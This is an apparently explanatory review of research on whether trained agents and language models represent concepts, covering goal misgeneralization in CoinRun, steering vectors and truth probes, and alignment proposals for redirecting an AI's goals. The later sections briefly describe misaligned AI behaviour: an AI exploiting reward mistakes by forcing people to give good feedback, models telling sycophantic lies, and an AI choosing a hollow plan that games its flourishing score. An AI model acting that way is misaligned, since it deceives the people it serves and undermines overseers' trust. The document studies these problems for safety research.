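Some models predict their own next features instead of the next observation. A model can meet this objective trivially by keeping its features constant. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* that the usual safeguards prevented this complete collapse, but the features of different states still grew more alike during training, which reduces the range of rewards that weighted sums of the features can express. They added to the objective a term that keeps the features different,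 and even a small amount of it improved the results.

With this change, the agent averaged about 613 points over the four tasks with the four-legged robot, compared with about 554 for a forward-backward agent and 171 for one with random features. With the walker it averaged about 624, well below the forward-backward agent's 764. Neither objective produced better features for every new reward. When the recorded data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, the simpler objective beat the other methods on five of six tasks. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to the other methods' need to make predictions about actions that the data do not contain.

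Designers can also choose an agent's features to suit the rewards they expect. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows how to train features to maximize the agent's average performance over an assumed range of future tasks. Even a very general assumption can produce useful features, because they also depend on how the world works. But an agent can do well on average and still do poorly on a task that is rare, as a sodium shortage is for a laboratory rat.

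### Agents with internal needs

In Keramati and Gutkin's theory of *homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2014), an agent has internal quantities to maintain, such as stores of energy or water. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explains that each quantity has an ideal level, and the agent's reward is the reduction in the quantity's distance from that level. Van Swieten and Bogacz's formula for the value of a drink follows from the same idea.

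The reward for the same drink thus changes with need, but what the agent does before drinking depends on what it has learned. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), the internal state changes continuously while the agent learns, and the agent has to keep acting to maintain it. A later version, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), puts the agent in a square environment, where it consumes resources according to its needs and its internal state drifts if it does nothing.

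These agents experience many need states during training. When an agent switches from one resource to another, it can draw on what it learned the last time it ran low on the second. Like a rat that has often drunk while thirsty, it has had the need before, so its quick change of behaviour is not evidence that it could respond to a need it had never experienced.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, lists models of sodium appetite among the applications of the theory. It also describes a version in which separate sub-agents, one for each need, compete to choose the next action. Keeping the needs separate, as in *Reward Bases*, prevents the agent from learning only a combined total. But a sub-agent that learns its values from experience would still have to experience the relevant shortage, unless it could calculate the value of an outcome in a new state.

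To imitate the salt-lever experiment, an experimenter would hold the agent's sodium at the ideal level throughout training and lower it only for the test. An agent that learned the value of each action directly, with its sodium level as an input, would not have seen that input change during training, so its behaviour after the drop would depend on how its network happened to generalize. An agent that predicted how much sodium each action would provide, then calculated the reward using its current sodium level, could adjust immediately.

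*Robust Successor Features* (2026) shows how much the variety of training can matter even when the agent knows the new reward. Agents moved around a grid and received a small penalty for each step. One version trained only with a penalty of 0.1. The experimenters then changed the penalty and gave this version the correct new weights, but its value estimates became much worse as the penalty moved away from 0.1. Its average error was 0.263, the highest of the four methods tested. The full version, which had trained with two different penalties and two levels of reliability in its movements, did better.

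Changing the step penalty is much simpler than introducing a new need for salt, but the same difficulty can arise whenever the best behaviour depends on the weights. The agent must predict what will happen if it follows a policy suited to the new weights. If it has never learned such a policy, predicting the relevant feature and having the correct weight are not enough.

### Going to the end of the level instead of the coin

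Agents can also pursue a proxy. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

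During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, just as saltiness and sodium always occur together when every salty food contains sodium, so the agent's experience gave it no reason to prefer the coin. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place on some levels. The more of these levels they included, the less often the agents ignored the coin.

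A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue it anywhere in the level. Even this small variation means that running to the end wall no longer always leads to the coin.

The number of coins an agent collects can give the wrong impression of what it is pursuing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end still got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end, and the small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

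The same study tested an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, but received no information about rewards there. Where the standard agent got stuck at the end of the level, this agent went back for the coin. Unlabelled examples in which the coin was not at the end of the level therefore helped it pursue the intended goal.

None of these experiments shows whether the original agent's network represented the coin. The network might have detected the coin but given it no weight, or it might have treated the coin as part of the scenery at the end of the level, since telling them apart had never affected its reward. Varying the coin's position could have helped in either case, by giving an existing feature more weight or by creating the feature. The agent that trained on unlabelled levels could also have learned the feature from those levels.

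An experimenter could separate the two possibilities by freezing the original network and training a small classifier to detect from the network's internal activity whether a coin is on the screen. If the classifier failed, the feature would probably be missing, or at least hard to recover. If it succeeded, the experimenter could retrain only the network's final layer on levels with the coin moved. If the agent then went for the coin, the original network must already have had a usable feature, like the models of Tu and colleagues that succeeded once given better weights.

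### Moving the destination of a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and colleagues studied a trained network that guides a mouse through a maze containing cheese. They identified 11 channels, or groups of related internal signals, that seemed to track the position of the cheese. They could make the mouse head for a different square by changing the activity in these channels while the network ran, without retraining it.

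To measure this, they calculated the normalized probability that the network would take the path to each target square. On 13 × 13 mazes, changing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. A single channel therefore accounted for most of the effect, though these averages are not the share of mazes in which the mouse reached the target. Placing the cheese itself on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Turner and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

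This is better evidence of an existing feature than anything in CoinRun. Part of the network represented where the cheese was, and the rest used that information to choose a direction. If this mouse walked past the cheese, it probably wasn't because the network failed to represent the cheese's location.

But the edits changed the network's information about where the cheese was and left its attraction to cheese intact, like making a rat expect salt from the lever that predicts sugar. A shortage of sodium instead changes how much the rat wants salt. A closer equivalent would leave the cheese's apparent position alone and change the value of reaching it, so that the mouse avoided the cheese or went to something else in the maze. For the mouse to go to something else, the network would also have to represent that thing and have learned how to reach it.

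## Experiments with steering language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Experimenters can steer one toward a concept by changing its internal activity while it runs, much as they sent the maze-solving mouse to a different square. If language models resemble the rats, steering should fail for concepts that the model represents badly or not at all, and some evidence suggests that it does. But steering also often fails for concepts that the model clearly has, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence that a concept is missing.

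Steering makes the model's later layers respond more as if the concept were present, so, like the edits to the maze network, it is only loosely comparable to a sodium shortage.

### Steering vectors and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called an activation. Each of its layers updates this list. To make a steering vector, an experimenter collects texts that show the concept and texts that don't, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

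v = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

While the model writes, the experimenter adds this vector to the activation h at the same layer:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

A *linear probe* tests whether the activations contain information about a concept. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights so that texts with the concept score higher than texts without it. Researchers then test the probe on new texts and often report its AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the texts backwards.

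A probe only reads the activations, so it can succeed with information that the model never uses.

### A vector that captures the wrong thing

Suppose a model's activation has just two numbers. One represents whether the text gives medical advice, and the other represents how formal it is. An experimenter wants to steer toward medical advice, but all the medical examples are formal and all the others are casual. The average activation is (1, 3) for the medical texts and (0, 0) for the rest, so the steering vector, which is the difference between them, is (1, 3). Adding it raises formality three times as much as medical content.

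The same vector can also serve as a probe if we take its dot product with each activation. The medical examples average 10 and the others 0, so a cut-off at 5 separates them well. But the probe misclassifies a formal letter about parking, at (0, 3), which scores 9, and casual medical advice, at (1, 0), which scores 1.

If the model had no number for medical advice, the vector would be (0, 3), which represents only formality. It would still separate the original examples, so the experimenter could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model had a concept of medical advice.

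Better examples fix the problem if the model represents both properties. If half the texts in each group are formal, the averages become (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), and the vector is (1, 0). This is the same remedy as moving the coin around in CoinRun.

### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering on 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each concept, another language model helped build 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense.

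To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave Gemma ten ordinary instructions per concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so an answer that mentioned the concept but ignored the instruction scored 0. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

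| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | – | 0.894 |

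A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks activations into many features without being told which concepts to look for. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept greatly improved detection but not steering. The linear probe and the mean-difference vector detected concepts almost equally well, but the vector steered more than twice as well. A probe can use any difference between the two sets of activations, including one with little effect on what the model writes.

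The high detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a probe could score well by picking up typical vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to Gemma's activations, reached 0.914.

Prompting worked far better than the mean-difference vector. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and Gemma received it before the main task. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger, while the vector scored about 0.24 on both. The larger model was therefore better at following instructions, but its concepts were no easier to reach by subtracting averages. Because Gemma could often express the concept when told to, missing concepts can't explain most of the gap between the two methods.

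A prompt has an advantage because it describes the concept in words and may supply information that the model lacks. But ReFT-r1 steered without such a description and still scored more than twice as high as the mean-difference vector, which suggests that a better direction was often available. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reached a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to select and label the features, steering came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and had scored 0.615 on *AxBench*.

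Billa (2026) proposes an explanation in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* for why steering can fail even when a probe detects the relevant information in a model's activations. He used short prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". A trained linear probe classified activations with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of the smaller Gemma model, but adding a steering vector at the early layers had no effect on the answer.

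Steering worked at layers where the answer was already in a form that the model's output step could use. Billa checked this with the *logit lens*, which involves applying the output step to an earlier layer to see which token ranks highest. A vector for "Paris" changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France" at layer 22, but had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the network. Across 24 pairs of answers on five models, a concept's best logit-lens score closely predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

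Billa distinguishes concepts that are absent from a layer, those that are present but not aligned with the output, and those that are aligned and can be steered. The second kind resembles a feature that is encoded but not readable. However, the model answers many of these prompts correctly, so its later layers must normally be able to use the early information. Adding an average difference at an early layer may be a poor imitation of what the model does there.

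Billa uses a more flexible probe, a small neural network, to test whether a concept is present at all. With facts about geography, it recovered every answer at its best layer, while the logit lens recovered 28%. But a flexible probe can also learn the task itself. It recovered most answers to prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," as early as layer 1, perhaps because it had learned from its own training examples that Thursday follows Wednesday. So its success doesn't prove that the model had computed the answer by that layer.

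The correlations are also partly due to concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without these concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 on the larger ones. Steering may also have little effect even when a concept is readable. In one family of prompts about gender, the vector pointed correctly at "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4 and steering hardly raised it.

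### What predicts unreliable steering

Researchers knew before *AxBench* that steering worked unevenly. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), by Daniel Tan and colleagues, found that results varied greatly between concepts and that vectors often pushed the model in the opposite direction to the intended one. They also warned that a vector may work only because of something incidental, such as the prompt's layout. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), describes one such problem in their results. Models tend to favour particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples are balanced.

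Tan and colleagues tested two models and found that behaviours that were hard to steer in one were generally hard to steer in the other. Steering vectors transferred best to new prompts when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. This fits the idea that steering needs a well-developed representation, but it is also a practical problem, since people mostly want to steer models toward things they don't already do.

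Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations. They tested one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering had the intended effect on average, but it made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

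Braun and colleagues found two signs that a steering vector would work. Each question gives its own difference between the activation for the desired answer and the activation for the other answer, and steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering vector. They conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a single coherent direction.

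Theory gives some reason to expect this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) draws on a result that if a model has correctly learned the odds of a concept being present or absent, all directions that make the concept more likely are parallel. If the examples for a concept point in scattered directions, the model may not have learned those odds well, or the examples may be poor ones that differ in many irrelevant ways.

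*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this work to six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of how strongly steering shifted the answers was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total spread of the activations within the two groups. The correlation was 0.76, so the ratio accounted for a little over half of the variation.

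They also ran a simulation where they knew the concept's true direction. The ratio tended to be higher when the steering vector pointed closer to that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. From this they suggest that the ratio predicts steering because it shows whether the vector matches the right feature.

This inference doesn't cover correlates that appear in every example. These do not average out, whereas the other features in the simulation varied at random and so mostly did. In the medical example, if each number also has a random variance of 0.25 within each group, the vector (1, 3), which mostly captures formality, has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. The correct vector (1, 0), made from the balanced texts, has a ratio of only about 0.18 because those texts vary so much in formality.

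Bhattarai and Alhanai's real datasets compare two answers to the same question. This removes many accidental differences between the groups, but not differences that always accompany the desired answer. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also questions whether good separation means that a vector has isolated one concept, arguing that the difference between two sets of activations usually combines several overlapping concepts.

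In open-ended writing, failures also depend on steering strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models toward 150 concepts and sorted 1.42 million responses into successes, responses that lacked the concept, and responses that no longer answered the prompt coherently. Averaged over all strengths, success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method. With stronger steering, fewer responses lacked the concept but more were incoherent. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts, so an experimenter who tries only one strength could easily miss it.

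Superficial properties, such as using emojis or writing in capitals, were the hardest to steer. Steering with the mean-difference vector succeeded about half as often for these properties as for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question. Fan and colleagues plausibly suggest that adding a single direction is a poor way to control formatting. It seems unlikely that the models represent capital letters worse than clarifying questions, so how easily a concept can be steered doesn't directly measure how well the model represents it.

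### Steering before and after a model learns a concept

A better test would apply the same method to one model before and after it learned a concept. A version of this test is possible because some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports steering checkpoints of CrystalCoder toward six emotions. Steering toward anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less strongly. Activations for angry scenarios also became easier to separate from those for other scenarios as training went on.

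The model could already write angry text when prompted, at a point when steering it toward anger did not yet work. So it had some representation of anger that the steering vector did not activate, as with many concepts in *AxBench*.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found a very different timetable when they tested four traits at 17 checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3 7B. Vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy were effective after only 0.22% of training. Humour, which they consider more demanding, was barely steerable even at the end.

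Differences in vector strength could explain part of the disagreement. The size of a model's activations changes a lot during training, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled each vector to match, whereas She and colleagues used the same strength throughout, which may have been wrong for the earlier checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built their vectors only from responses that clearly showed the trait, which should have given cleaner directions. Neither difference explains why humour lagged so far behind evil when the method was the same. That gap is better evidence that some concepts become steerable later than others.

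The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. They still steered the finished model, which developers had trained further to act as an assistant. A vector therefore does not have to match the model's best direction closely, provided the rest of the vector does no harm.

Neither study properly tests a model that lacks the concept. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could make a vector only once the model could write coherent text that showed the trait, so the concept may already have been present in earlier checkpoints that produced no usable examples. With She and colleagues' method, an early failure could mean that the model had no suitable representation, that the vector was too noisy or that the steering strength was wrong.

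*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) reports that models are more likely to encode a fact in a simple linear form if its subject and object often appeared together in the training text. Steering vectors should therefore work less well for obscure facts, but this finding is about representations and is not a test of steering.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trains invented words while keeping the rest of the model frozen, then uses them in prompts to control what the model writes. Since the rest of the model does not change, a new word probably calls up behaviour the model could already produce rather than teaching it a new concept.

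No published experiment appears to have steered a model toward an invented concept both before and after the model learned it. Such an experiment could use a fictional festival with a dozen customs that do not normally go together. One copy of a model would train on documents about the festival. A control copy would train on documents that shuffled the same customs among many festivals, so they would contain the same words but no consistent concept to learn.

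The experimenters would then use passages that mention only half the customs to make a steering vector for the original model and for each copy. If the first copy's vector captures the festival, that copy should start to write about the other half too when the vector is added. They could also add the same vector to the original model. If the original still wrote nothing about the missing customs, a poor vector could not be the reason, and the original probably had no representation of the festival for the vector to act on.

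### Whether a direction holds for new examples

A vector that works well on one set of examples may have captured a correlate that is absent from another. Researchers have examined this problem most closely with truth. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions in the activations of language models that separate true statements from false ones and carry over to other subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the wording alone could explain this. In one case, probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities were tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. They were 96% and 99% accurate on two sizes of Llama 2. A classifier that saw only the wording was 50% accurate, no better than chance, so the probes had evidently detected more than phrasing.

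Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe trained only on plain statements can fail when the word "not" appears. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onward, but at layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0. It labelled almost every true negated statement false and almost every false one true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

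An AUROC of 0 requires a consistent signal, so the early layers did contain relevant information. The probe may have detected whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France. They belong together both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. At that depth the model may not yet have combined the fact with the "not". When the probe is trained on plain and negated statements together, as in the test on translations, belonging together no longer predicts truth.

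Levinstein and Herrmann's result may also depend on the model they studied. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the model matters more than the kind of probe, and sets out to compare models from Llama 2 7B to the more capable Llama 3.1 70B.

Other changes of subject or format cause similar problems. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found widespread failures when truth probes were moved between tasks on three models. The probes' directions usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and only probes with similar directions transferred. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found good transfer among five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. But probes trained on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, did not transfer to those types. With another type of lying, the AUROC was about 0.28, well below chance.

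Despite these failures, the model may still have a general representation of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also trained one probe on all the types together, and that probe did well on every type, so at least one direction worked for all of them. Each narrow probe had probably combined this direction with features of its own training examples, as the medical vector combined medicine with formality.

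*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports similar results. A probe trained on a set of common misconceptions had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of invented answers. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. The paper takes this to mean that the information was present in a different direction. The new probe could instead have learned superficial features of the invented answers' wording, which a wording-only comparison would reveal.

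Training probes on three datasets together raised their performance on new datasets by 23 to 42 percentage points in three of the newer models, but by at most about 5 points in the much older GPT-2 models. Better examples helped only when the model had a general representation of the concept for the probe to find. The small gains in GPT-2 therefore come closer to showing that a concept is poorly represented than most steering failures do. These results concern detection, though, and the general probes would have to be tested separately as steering vectors.

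Some steering vectors carry over to new formats. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), researchers took a vector for "antonym" from English examples and added it while Llama 3.1 70B processed a Spanish prompt. The model gave the Spanish antonym, so it seems that the vector captured the relation between opposites and the prompt determined the language. In the same paper, function vectors, another common type, depended on the format of the question.

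### Finding out why steering failed

An attempt to steer a model can fail for at least four reasons. The model may not encode the concept, may encode it in a form that the method misses, or may encode it but not use it when generating text. These three failures look much the same. The fourth possibility is that the representation the vector acts on covers the wrong cases, in which case steering can appear to have worked.

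*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses steering vectors for 58 concepts, each made from 64 pairs of passages. It leaves out xylophones because the vector did not make the model, Qwen, talk about them. The paper does not investigate why. A useful start would be to try more strengths and layers, and to ask Qwen how a xylophone differs from a glockenspiel. A good answer would make it unlikely that Qwen lacks the concept.

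Prompting cannot settle the other possibilities, but experimenters could test them by replacing whole activations. They would run the model on two prompts that are as alike as possible except that one involves a xylophone and the other a drum. During the drum prompt, they would replace the activation at one layer with the corresponding activation from the xylophone prompt. This transfers everything the layer encodes at that point, so experimenters would not need to find the right direction.

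| Explanation | Probe for the concept | Replacing whole activations | Trying other vectors and layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails, or does no better than wording alone | No effect specific to the concept | Fails |
| Encoded in a form the method misses | Succeeds, though it may need to be nonlinear | Changes the output | Can succeed |
| Encoded but not used | Succeeds | No effect | Fails |
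| Wrong extension | Succeeds on the usual examples but fails on ones chosen to separate the correlate | Changes the output | Steers toward the correlate unless the examples change |

A successful replacement is good evidence that the model uses something in the activation, but the two prompts may differ in more than the concept. A failed replacement is evidence only about that layer and position, since the model may have copied the information elsewhere. Failed probes cannot prove that a concept is absent, because a better probe might find it. The evidence for absence is strongest when the same procedure fails on the original model and succeeds after the model has learned the concept, as in the proposed festival experiment.

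The results so far best support the second explanation. *AxBench* found better directions than the mean difference, and Billa found better layers. Good evidence for the third explanation is harder to find. Billa's early layers seem to fit it, but the model must normally use that information somehow to answer correctly.

Detecting that a concept covers the wrong cases requires reading the steered text carefully. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered a small Gemma 3 model toward "evil". At low strengths, the model mostly produced loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad". The language model judging the output counted these as evil, so the steering scored as successful even though the output had only become gloomier.

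Better examples could then show whether the problem lies in the vector or the model. Without retraining the model, the experimenters could make a new vector from evil characters who are cheerful and kind ones who are miserable. If the new vector produced cheerful villains, the model already represented evil separately from gloom, and the old vector had combined them. If no vector or probe could separate the two, the model's own category would probably be too broad, and the model would need further training before anyone could steer it toward evil alone.

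## Arguments about steering AI toward concepts it represents poorly

Two proposals for controlling advanced AI involve finding a suitable concept inside a trained system and making the system pursue it. Both would change what the system wants without changing what it has learned about the world, much as a sodium shortage does in a rat. They therefore work only if the system has a concept that matches what people want, including in situations that never came up in training.

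### Two proposals that need a good concept

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns roughly as a brain does over a lifetime. One part would come up with thoughts and plans, and another would assign a value to each thought. Byrnes suggests finding the internal activity that represents "human flourishing" and editing the second part to give this activity a very high value. Developers could find the activity by, for example, showing the system videos and recording what becomes active when someone says the words.

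Byrnes compares the edit to hearing your greatest hero say that the moon is wonderful. You might start gazing at the moon, collect moon-themed cards and hate the idea of a villain blowing it up, although nobody taught you each of these wants separately. In Byrnes's simplified model, a thought's value is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so raising the moon's value makes many plans that involve the moon more attractive.

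The plan assumes that the system learns the concept before anyone makes the edit. Byrnes expects any system that has seen a lot of human language to learn it, because the system has to work out what people mean. He also thinks the target has to be a single concept that real situations can match more or less closely, so he rejects the total well-being of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are, which is a thought with several steps.

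In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls his proposal "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that the AI has a concept for some suitable target, such as human values or what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to reach any goal it is given. Developers would locate both and make the concept the goal of the search. Wentworth thinks they would probably have to write the target using the AI's concepts, since they might not find it ready-made. He guesses that the user's intention would be easier to express this way than human values.

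The search process might not be easy to redirect, because efficient search often relies on shortcuts that suit one goal. A route planner that has learned which roads usually lead to the airport will be bad at finding routes to the harbour, even if it represents the harbour perfectly. Developers would then have to change the shortcuts as well as the goal.

Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about his plan. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes a dilemma. If an AI keeps updating its desires to match its reward, it will learn to exploit mistakes in the reward, for example by forcing people to give it good feedback. If developers stop the updates, the AI's desires stay tied to an old concept while its understanding of the world changes. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that the plan seems to clash with continuous learning and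 new situations. He is also uneasy about creating a kind of motivation that no previous agent has had.

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth still intends to retarget the search, but he thinks researchers first need to understand which concepts different minds share. Even in 2022, he thought the method was not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

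### Why capable systems might learn the right concepts

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that evolution could not have made our ancestors want to maximize their genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. AI systems, by contrast, will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development. The essay accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but claims that a concept is more likely to shape what a system wants if the system has it early.

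Wentworth makes a more general argument, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that aligning an AI takes less effort the closer its internal representations are to human ones.

Wentworth's main example is a gas in a closed box. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows. Soon the details of how the molecules started out no longer help predict what the gas will do. Only a few quantities still help, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have reason to represent these quantities.

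Nobody has a comparable derivation for honesty or human welfare. A reader's comment on *The Plan* objects that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. Wentworth says his theory explains a good deal about what information a mind needs but much less about how the mind represents it. In *The Plan* (2023), he gave only about a 10% chance that rewarding AI systems in the obvious ways, and fixing problems as they arose, would make them want what people want. He did expect the part of the argument about shared concepts to hold.

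People often write about love and honesty, so a language model that predicts their writing well needs some representation of how they use these words. Such a model is unlikely to lack the concept of honesty altogether. But people mostly write about situations they know, so a concept learned from their writing may be unclear in unfamiliar ones.

### When a concept fits only familiar cases

The things that make up human flourishing, such as health, pleasure, friendship and freedom, tend to occur together in ordinary life. A new technology could separate them, for instance a drug that made people permanently content but uninterested in making choices. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the problem of extending a concept to such cases *concept extrapolation*.

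Byrnes raises a similar case in his 2023 plan. An AI that values human flourishing might stop people from modifying themselves into something slightly different, because "transhuman flourishing" does not closely match its concept of human flourishing. He says developers would have no control over how the AI resolved such questions and could only hope it resolved them well.

Even rare mistakes in a concept matter when a powerful planner relies on it. Suppose an AI uses its concept of flourishing to score 1,000 plans. It scores 999 of them accurately, all between 0 and 8. The remaining plan is to film actors pretending to lead happy lives, which would help nobody, but the AI gives it a 9. The AI then chooses that plan because it has the highest score. A planner that could consider more plans would be more likely to come across such mistakes.

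One reply is that an AI that valued flourishing would not want to deceive itself about flourishing. Byrnes points out that someone who loves the moon would not tape a paper circle to the ceiling and make themselves believe it was the moon. They would judge that plan by their present values, and it would do nothing for the real moon.

This works only if the value is attached to the right thing, because the mechanism that protects a good concept from corruption can also prevent a bad one from being corrected. A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* argues that a person who knows the moon only as a white circle overhead will be satisfied with a paper moon. If someone then explains that the moon is a distant rock, the person will judge this new goal by their existing value, which the paper moon already satisfies, and may reject it. The commenter sees the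 same problem in people who say they value harmony but avoid every argument, which leaves their conflicts unresolved.

Another reply is that people often extend their concepts to new cases, and that capable AI systems can too. Language models can already discuss unfamiliar moral problems in detail. But a person who imagines taking the contentment drug can also notice how the idea makes them feel and revise their view of flourishing, while an AI whose desires had been fixed by an edit could rely only on the concept.

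Developers could instead ask the AI to pursue whatever people would want after learning more and thinking carefully, an idea known as *coherent extrapolated volition*. This would leave the hard cases to human judgement. Byrnes doubts that such an abstract idea would work in his plan, because he could not recognize a situation that matched it. The closest matches in his own mind are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments.

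### When the system's categories differ from ours

A system may also replace the categories in which its developers defined its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a new ontology, its old goal may no longer have a clear meaning, and the agent has to settle on a meaning before it can plan.

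Suppose eighteenth-century engineers had built a machine to conserve caloric, the fluid that many scientists then believed carried heat. Once the machine learned that heat is the motion of particles, it would have no caloric to conserve. It could conserve energy, keep things warm or do nothing, but its better understanding of physics would not determine which it should do. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for making such choices.

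People who gave up the caloric theory of heat still wanted to be warm, and they could still feel warmth whatever they believed about its cause. A goal can therefore survive a change of theory if something outside the theory still identifies what matters. The natural abstraction hypothesis is another reason for optimism, since useful high-level concepts such as temperature often survive when the explanation for them changes. Wentworth also suggests that an AI should be competent enough to handle such changes before developers rely on its concepts. Competence helps the AI find good new categories, but it does not by itself show which of them people care about.

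The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, described a related problem in its 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and fool the camera with a picture of it. The AI may internally represent that the diamond is gone, but its developers don't know which part of its activity carries that information. Finding the part of the AI's model of the world that corresponds to the diamond in our own model is called *ontology identification*.

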